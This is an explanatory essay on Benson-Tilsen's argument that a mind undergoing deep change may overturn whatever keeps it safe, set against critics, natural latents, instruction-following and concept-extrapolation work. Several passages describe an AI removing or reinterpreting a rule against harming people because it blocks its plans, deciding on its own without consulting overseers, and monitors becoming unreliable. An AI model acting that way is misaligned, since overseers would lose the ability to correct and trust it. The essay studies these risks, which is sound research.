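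The answer has to apply to a mind that grows mostly on its own. A designer might say that the mind's effects are whatever the designer built in. This may be true if the designer governs every detail, but then the mind will have no creativity and be nearly useless. If the mind does create new ideas, the designer still has to explain how those ideas connect to the mind's effects. Benson-Tilsen calls switching between these two pictures a "shell game".

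### What can survive deep change

Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* that many theoretical obstacles to alignment come from reflective stability, the problem that an AI might disable an alignment mechanism if it had the option. In a LessWrong post the same year, TsviBT argued in six steps that this problem is unavoidable.

A highly capable mind has a source of knowledge, and that source involves deep change. The first claim is hard to dispute. The second depends on what counts as deep, which Benson-Tilsen explained using the example of a Bayesian reasoner, a program that assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates them as data come in. Its probabilities change constantly, but the rule for updating them and the machinery that turns hypotheses into predictions stay the same. This architecture looks stable, perhaps even if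 the program can modify itself.

Benson-Tilsen replied that "the agency you can write down is not the true agency". As such a program developed, it might start to reason with structures other than the ones its programmers labeled "hypotheses". The original update rule could still be running, but an observer watching it would no longer see the program's real reasoning. The same could happen to an agent with an explicit utility function.

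The argument's third step is that a lot of deep change brings strong goal-pursuits, which act on everything in the mind. This step has the least support because it relies on the post's tentative reasons for expecting agency to come with novelty. Someone who rejects those reasons can accept that a mind changes deeply and still doubt that anything in it pushes for particular changes.

The claim that nothing lasts "unless it has to stick around" when there are many strong goal-pursuits is too strong if taken literally. Old software often contains unused functions because nobody would gain much by deleting them. But a mind usually has something to gain by removing a safety property. A rule against harming people blocks some plans, so any goal those plans would serve gives the mind a reason to remove or reinterpret the rule.

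In the last two steps, Benson-Tilsen concludes that anyone who wants a property such as "this machine doesn't kill all humans" to last needs to know what can last under this pressure, and in what context. Anything that lasts and helps determine the mind's goals must influence those goals in a way that keeps it in place.

Benson-Tilsen claims that the parts people now regard as a mind's core architecture will probably be overturned, but allows for "exceptions and nuances and possible escape routes" and guesses that whatever determines a mind's ultimate effects would become stable in some important senses. In a 2026 discussion, Benson-Tilsen gave a personal example of something that could last, a decision never to torture anyone pointlessly, which would hold even if the person who made it changed radically in other ways.

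*Ah Motiva 2* contains a more detailed candidate. People who value parliamentary government want a parliament to settle each new question, whatever the answer is. This value can apply to issues nobody had thought of when they adopted it. In the medical example, an AI that deferred to the patient's informed choice would have a way to decide whether A2 was good enough, even though no one had told it about silent infections.

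But a process like this lasts only if it can take in whatever is new. A parliament that did not understand a powerful technology would lose control to people who did. Benson-Tilsen adds that the new technology might be a way of thinking, which the parliament would also have to understand, even if only to suppress it. The example clarifies the requirement, but Benson-Tilsen does not explain how to build such a value into a machine.

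### How this differs from earlier work at MIRI

MIRI researchers had studied a related question under the name "tiling". The wiki entry *tiling agents* explains that an agent that creates successors needs some way to trust that they will keep similar goals. A logic-based agent could get this trust by proving that whatever its successors conclude is true. But Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove, for every statement, that if the system proves the statement then it is true. An agent therefore cannot establish in this way that a successor with the same axioms is reliable.

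*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that this obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. It sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility, including several that use updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it received its evidence.

This research starts with an agent whose form is known and asks whether that form will persist. Benson-Tilsen doubts that the form people write down will keep describing how the mind works. This difference affects which results would be reassuring. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about tiling research, hoped to make progress by assuming a "fixed meta level", a learning algorithm that stays the same while the AI it produces becomes very powerful. If Benson-Tilsen's argument is right, a powerful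 enough AI might change that level too. Benson-Tilsen still considers the older work relevant, but describes the newer argument as simpler and more radical.

Besides tiling, the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* covers research on agents that tolerate their programmers' mistakes and agents that reliably learn what to value. Benson-Tilsen's argument raises the question of whether that tolerance or those learned values would survive once the agent's concepts changed.

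Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made a related argument in 2022 about what he called the "sharp left turn". He expected that an AI's abilities would at some point start to generalize far beyond its training, while whatever had made it behave well would not. Benson-Tilsen's argument also applies to gradual change, if a steady flow of new ideas eventually changes what the mind's values consist of. Gradual change would give overseers more time to respond but might be harder to notice.

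### What research the argument favors

The later texts together support first studying what can persist through deep change in a mind and what determines the mind's ultimate effects, though the post itself does not rank research problems. Methods that assume fixed concepts would come later. For example, a monitor might detect an AI's concept of deception very accurately but become unreliable if the AI reorganized the way it thinks about other people. Such a monitor could still be valuable for an AI that doesn't change this much.

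Benson-Tilsen's *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (November 2025) recommends ways to work on questions like these. The advice draws on about a decade of attempts, but Benson-Tilsen says it comes without evidence or justification. It recommends that new researchers spend much of their time proposing complete designs for a safe and useful AGI and then finding the fundamental reason each one fails. Complete designs are better for this than separate components because they reveal when a proposal only moves a difficulty from one part to another. The advice also encourages researchers to generalize boldly from each failure, by looking for conditions that every successful proposal would have to meet, and to question basic ideas such as what a concept is. It describes "The fraught voyage of aligned novelty" as a compressed collection of core challenges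 that "probably won't be very useful" to newcomers.

In the comments, Benson-Tilsen compared the field to an attempt to reach the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. In this comparison, most current alignment research is like making better sketches of the moon with the naked eye. Some interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI systems, is like learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to telescopes and cameras. Most research on the theory of agents is like mathematics that will lead to calculus, but very slowly. Benson-Tilsen thinks a faster approach may exist but doesn't know what it is. The comparison is one researcher's judgment, but it fits the argument that if the necessary concepts are missing, more careful observation with the existing ones may not supply them.

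Benson-Tilsen still sees value in current research that helps other people understand the risks of AI, because it could help slow the development of more capable systems. Benson-Tilsen puts stopping that development ahead of technical alignment work, and also calls human intelligence amplification (making people more intelligent) "a better investment". In the 2026 discussion, Benson-Tilsen mentioned having left AGI alignment research.

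## Where other researchers disagree, and what the evidence shows

The research that Benson-Tilsen's argument favors makes sense only if a growing mind is likely to overturn whatever its makers relied on to keep it safe. Critics have addressed this claim in replies to the companion essays and to the later six-step argument about reflective stability. Some doubt that a mind would change so fundamentally. Others accept that it might, but think a single well-understood design, an AI that keeps accepting correction, or a good way of checking results could be enough.

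### How deep the change goes

If the six-step argument is right, strong goal-pursuits in a changing mind will remove almost everything that doesn't have to stay. Benson-Tilsen told one reader that the overturning would probably come "pretty soon" and be thorough, and gave human culture as an example. A culture is analogous to a biological species in interesting ways, but it isn't just another species. The example also supports the critics, though, because culture transformed what people do while leaving the brain's basic machinery much as it was, and parents in very different cultures still care for their children.

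The reader doubted that even an extremely capable mind would find it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself from the ground up. A mind that works well has some reason to leave its foundations alone, because rebuilding them takes effort and might fail. Benson-Tilsen replied that the claim was mainly about what people now regard as core architecture, and admitted having no idea what happens in the limit.

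Another reader said the argument was too unclear to analyze, especially the steps from knowledge to deep change and from deep change to strong goal-pursuits. This complaint is fair because Benson-Tilsen describes deep change with examples but gives no measure of depth. Two people could therefore watch the same mind and disagree about whether it had changed deeply.

Another reply gave positive reasons to expect some structure to last. Every mind has limited energy and space. Long connections use more of both than short ones, so parts that work together tend to end up close together, forming modules. Past a certain size, it is also better to have several specialized units than one bigger one, which may be why large organisms have many cells and computers run many separate software packages. These pressures would act on an alien mind too. But they would preserve modules regardless of their purpose,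 and an overseer needs to know whether the mind will keep its concern for people.

Benson-Tilsen agrees that every mind faces constraints. For instance, nobody can know what is in a closed cupboard without looking. But a constraint can hold in theory and still fail to limit a mind as people expected. For example, a generative AI model can "hypercompress" an image, storing it in far less space than seemed possible, because the model already contains so much information about what images look like. Benson-Tilsen thinks people understand the constraints on goals much less than they understand those on probability, and cannot yet use either to control a mind.

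Benson-Tilsen also allows that a mind could make some commitments permanent, so both sides expect something to last, but they disagree about whether anyone can predict what. Researchers could test this by writing down which of the features that steer an AI agent they expect to survive, then letting the agent revise its own concepts and code over a long period. If their predictions held through large changes, the critics would have the better case.

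### Concepts that carry over

The most precise reason for optimism comes from a theorem about when one mind's concepts must have a counterpart in another's. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with hidden variables, or latents. Alice's latent is Λᴬ and Bob's is Λᴮ, and the two may look nothing alike. The theorem uses three conditions:

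- **Agreement on observables:** Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λᴬ in Alice's model, and independent given Λᴮ in Bob's. Each latent therefore accounts for everything that connects the two observations.
- **Redundancy:** Alice could work out Λᴬ from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, so Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

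A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is "natural". Given agreement and mediation, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of whatever latent Bob uses if and only if hers is natural.

The proof starts from the requirement that Bob's latent account for all the information X₁ and X₂ share. If Alice can determine her latent from either observation, it is part of that shared information, so Bob's latent must determine it. Conversely, Bob can use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ accounts for its own connection with X₂. Alice's guarantee must cover that case, so X₁ alone must determine her latent. The same reasoning applies to X₂, which gives redundancy.

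Temperature is a good example. Two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, and an observer can estimate it closely from either chunk. Apart from that shared temperature, the molecules in one chunk are roughly independent of those in the other.

The result also holds when mediation and redundancy are only approximate. Suppose Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Someone who saw only the second batch would have, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, compared with a full bit for the toss of a fair coin. According to the theorem, someone who knew the bias would have at most about twice that uncertainty, or 0.12 bits.

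The theorem bears directly on alienness. In the earlier medical example, an AI discovers that some patients without symptoms still have an infection. Suppose that each of two laboratory tests reveals whether the infection is gone, and that nothing else connects their results. Then any mind that makes the same predictions as doctors about both tests, and can explain why the tests agree, must have something in its model that determines whether the infection is gone. This holds even if doctors could not understand the mind's theory of biology, and they would not need to run a counterpart of its thoughts.

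The theorem is harder to apply to a mind that has gone far beyond people. Its guarantee can fail when there are small errors in the agreement condition, and an AI worth building would predict many things better than its makers do. A commenter on *Natural Latents* pointed out that a version for approximate agreement would be very powerful, because it would cover every subject on which a superintelligence is only slightly better than humanity. A variant that uses Solomonoff induction does tolerate such errors. But Wentworth and Lorell withdrew a related proof, which would have derived these strict natural latents from a looser, probabilistic kind, after finding a fatal flaw in it.

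Another commenter noted that people often care about things that ordinary sensor readings do not determine, which may include whether a patient freely agreed to a treatment. Even where a counterpart must exist, someone still has to find it. The AI also has to care about it, since an AI could keep a good concept of infection but stop trying to cure anyone.

There is some evidence that different minds converge on similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell mention that babies learn words from a handful of examples, that neural networks contain structure people can interpret, and that engineers can graft or merge separately trained networks. They conclude that convergence is largely the default. But these networks all learned from text, photographs and code that people produced, so they may resemble one another because their data are similar. One of the two also warned against applying the theory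 directly to language models. A more informative experiment would be to train systems on data remote from human experience, such as measurements of individual molecules, and then look for human concepts in those systems. The results would bear most on Benson-Tilsen's argument in subjects where the systems predicted much better than people do.

### One design or minds in general

Even if many minds change unpredictably, engineers might need only one that doesn't. In an essay on what determines a mind's effects, Benson-Tilsen had called it "out of order" to design a mind with specifiable effects before understanding how minds in general come to have the effects they do. Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, objected that it is often easier to design something that works predictably than to verify that an arbitrary example does. Programmers can write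 programs they can prove correct, although they cannot verify every program they are given.

The exchange took place under *We are confused about agency*, a post that Wyeth published in February 2026. Researchers who study the theory of agents often repeat the title's claim, but Wyeth is about 65% confident that it misdescribes what people know. Economics, decision theory, learning theory and several other fields already share useful concepts of agency. Wyeth compares agency to biological life, which has general principles such as evolution but also many different mechanisms. On this view, researchers should focus on specific puzzles, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it.

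Benson-Tilsen accepted that people may not need to understand most minds, and that the essay was wrong or unclear if it implied otherwise, but still thinks that designing one mind takes a good deal of general understanding, because the designer must know which of its elements will last. Wyeth had also doubted that there is a clean answer to what determines a mind's effects, since there seems to be none for an embryo or an ecosystem. Benson-Tilsen replied that a mind is different because it can aim itself, whereas an embryo that is disturbed enough will not return to its original course.

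They also disagreed about how much existing theory explains. Wyeth thinks one person could unify what various fields know and explain agency almost as well as evolution and genetics explain biology. Benson-Tilsen called this "kind of a low bar". A biologist in 1900 knew about evolution but not about the networks of genes that switch one another on and off, so lacked ideas needed to understand life. Wyeth agreed that alignment needs further concepts but expects them to be specific to alignment, whereas Benson-Tilsen thinks they are central to what a mind is.

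Another commenter compared current theory to physics before Einstein, arguing that anomalies in the standard model, in which an agent maximizes expected utility, suggest that a better theory exists. Wyeth answered that this model works well for ideal agents with unlimited computing power, and that there may be no elegant theory for agents with limits. Someone then argued that a theory of limited agents should turn into the ideal theory as the limits are lifted. Wyeth replied that a clean theory would have to do this, but that this doesn't show one exists. Benson-Tilsen doesn't think the theory has to be elegant. A laptop's operating system can't be simple, because it must deal with a keyboard, a screen and several kinds of memory. It is still far easier to understand than a heap of machine code, since its programmers built it in layers on clear principles.

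Wyeth is right that a designer can choose an unusually tractable case. But verified programs support his view less than they seem to, because they do only what their programmers wrote, while a mind on a voyage of novelty creates much of its own structure. Wyeth concedes that even agents with a good theoretical justification tend to become opaque as they run. The case for a single design would be much stronger if someone proved a useful safety property of a small learning system and the property still held after the system acquired concepts its designers had not given it. One such success would refute the claim that a general theory has to come first. Repeated failures would prove less, but they would suggest a general obstacle if they all had the same cause.

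### Keeping goals up to date

People could also let a mind's concepts change and correct its goals along the way. Benson-Tilsen makes this a requirement, adding to the image of Neurath's ship that the mind "has to stay correctable" while its elements change.

Seth Herd would make correction the purpose of the whole system. In May 2024, Herd's *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* proposed an AI whose central goal is to do what people mean by their instructions and to check with them when necessary. Its makers would not have to specify human values precisely and permanently, and the AI could help them keep it aligned as it became smarter. Such a system tolerates more mistakes than one with fixed values, because people can explain further and the AI can ask questions.

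One reader of the six-step argument took the problem of reflective stability seriously but still thought this approach was viable. The reader thought much of "prosaic" alignment research, which starts from current machine-learning methods, implicitly assumes it. The reader also saw that it might fail if an AI that keeps learning concluded that what people mean by "human" applies to some artificial minds as well, and started to count their instructions too.

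In a later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd was less confident that the approach is easy but more confident that developers will use it, and wanted researchers to look for its failures before anyone builds AGI. Benson-Tilsen's point that autonomy makes it more important to get values right at the start suggests looking at cases where the AI works autonomously. Herd's approach works best when the work divides into steps that people can review.

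Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, focuses on extending the concepts themselves. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview with Daniel Filan, he uses "model splintering" for what happens when the concepts behind a goal break down in a new situation, and "concept extrapolation" for extending them to it. Extending a concept can be as trivial as recognizing a car painted a new color. Sometimes a concept has more than one natural successor. The old idea of temperature, for example, led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how heat feels.

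Moral concepts can also survive this process. Armstrong sees votes for women as a fairly direct extension of the statement that "all men are created equal", although its writers didn't intend this. He doesn't claim that such extensions will always work, and says that no theory shows they must succeed or must fail. On this account, instruction-following itself depends on concept extrapolation, because the idea of a corrigible superintelligence extends the familiar idea of a well-intentioned assistant.

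*CoinRun* (2023) tested the idea in a simple video game. An agent earns a reward only for collecting a coin, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers trained a standard agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. Agents trained this way typically learn to run to the right and ignore the coin if it is somewhere else. A second agent, which used a concept extrapolation algorithm, kept learning without rewards in levels where the coin had moved, and compared what it saw there with its earlier experience. This left two candidate goals, and one extra bit of information settled which was correct. The agent then went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

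The experiment shows that an agent can discover that its training left its goal ambiguous and resolve the ambiguity with very little help. But both candidate goals were easy for people to understand. On a long voyage of novelty, the AI might have to ask its overseers to choose between two things they have no concepts for.

A more cautious version of the agent did not use the extra bit and maximized the average of the two candidate rewards. Averaging also gives a sensible answer in the medical example. Suppose one candidate reward assigns 1 to every symptom-free patient, infected or not, and the other assigns 1 only to those whose infection is gone. The average is then 1 for a patient without infection and 0.5 for a patient with a silent infection. Drug p, which relieves symptoms 90% of the time but leaves the infection, scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Drug q, which cures 60% of patients, scores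 0.6, so the AI chooses q.

This depends on which candidates the AI considers. If it adds a third that values only patients with a silent infection, both kinds of patient are worth ⅔ on average, and the AI goes back to drug p. No doctor would take the third candidate seriously, but an AI needs some reason to leave it out. Filan raised a similar problem about a person who wants a high bank balance. In principle, that wish could reverse when the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and no compromise would satisfy both versions of the wish. Armstrong proposed ignoring such reversals unless the person's behavior suggests them. This is sensible for blockchains, but harder to apply when an AI has found a distinction that might matter and that nobody has thought about before.

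Experimenters could reproduce that situation by hiding an important distinction from the people who oversee an AI. If the AI reliably found the distinction, explained it to them and waited for their decision, even when waiting had drawbacks, this would support Herd and Armstrong. If it made the decision itself and carried on, the concern about autonomy would look justified.

### Checking results instead of understanding

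In mathematics, people can already benefit from reasoning they don't follow. A computer can check a formal proof by testing whether each step obeys a fixed set of rules, even if the proof runs to millions of lines and uses ideas no mathematician has had. People only have to trust the checker and make sure the formal statement means what they think it means. They can then use the theorem and ignore the proof, so it doesn't matter to them whether the AI had another reason for choosing that proof.

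This is an exception to Benson-Tilsen's argument. It could cover any work that people can reduce to a precise criterion, including much software.

A plan for changing the world differs from a proof because people have no complete formal statement of what they want from it. They can check that a plan meets the conditions they thought of, but many plans will meet those conditions and differ in other ways. This is the "X-and-only-X" problem that tsvibt mentions. A plan's effects also depend on facts about the world that no set of formal rules contains, and they continue after people have approved it. People may discover that a plan is mistaken only by carrying it out, whereas a checker can reject a mistaken proof before it does any harm.

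Experiments can fill part of the gap. An engineer can test a model of a bridge, and a company can try a drug on a few hundred patients before selling it. But people have to decide what to measure. If the people running a trial didn't know to look for silent infections, they would record only symptoms, and drug p would look better than drug q no matter how many patients took part.

Checking therefore works best when people already have the concepts they need to say what a good result is, and Benson-Tilsen's argument concerns the cases where they don't. How many ambitious uses of AI fall into each group is an empirical question. Researchers could investigate it by planting two kinds of flaws in proposed plans, those that reviewers could describe in familiar terms and those that depend on scientific ideas the reviewers never learned. If the reviewers' tests caught both kinds about equally often,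 people could rely on checking much more widely than Benson-Tilsen expects.
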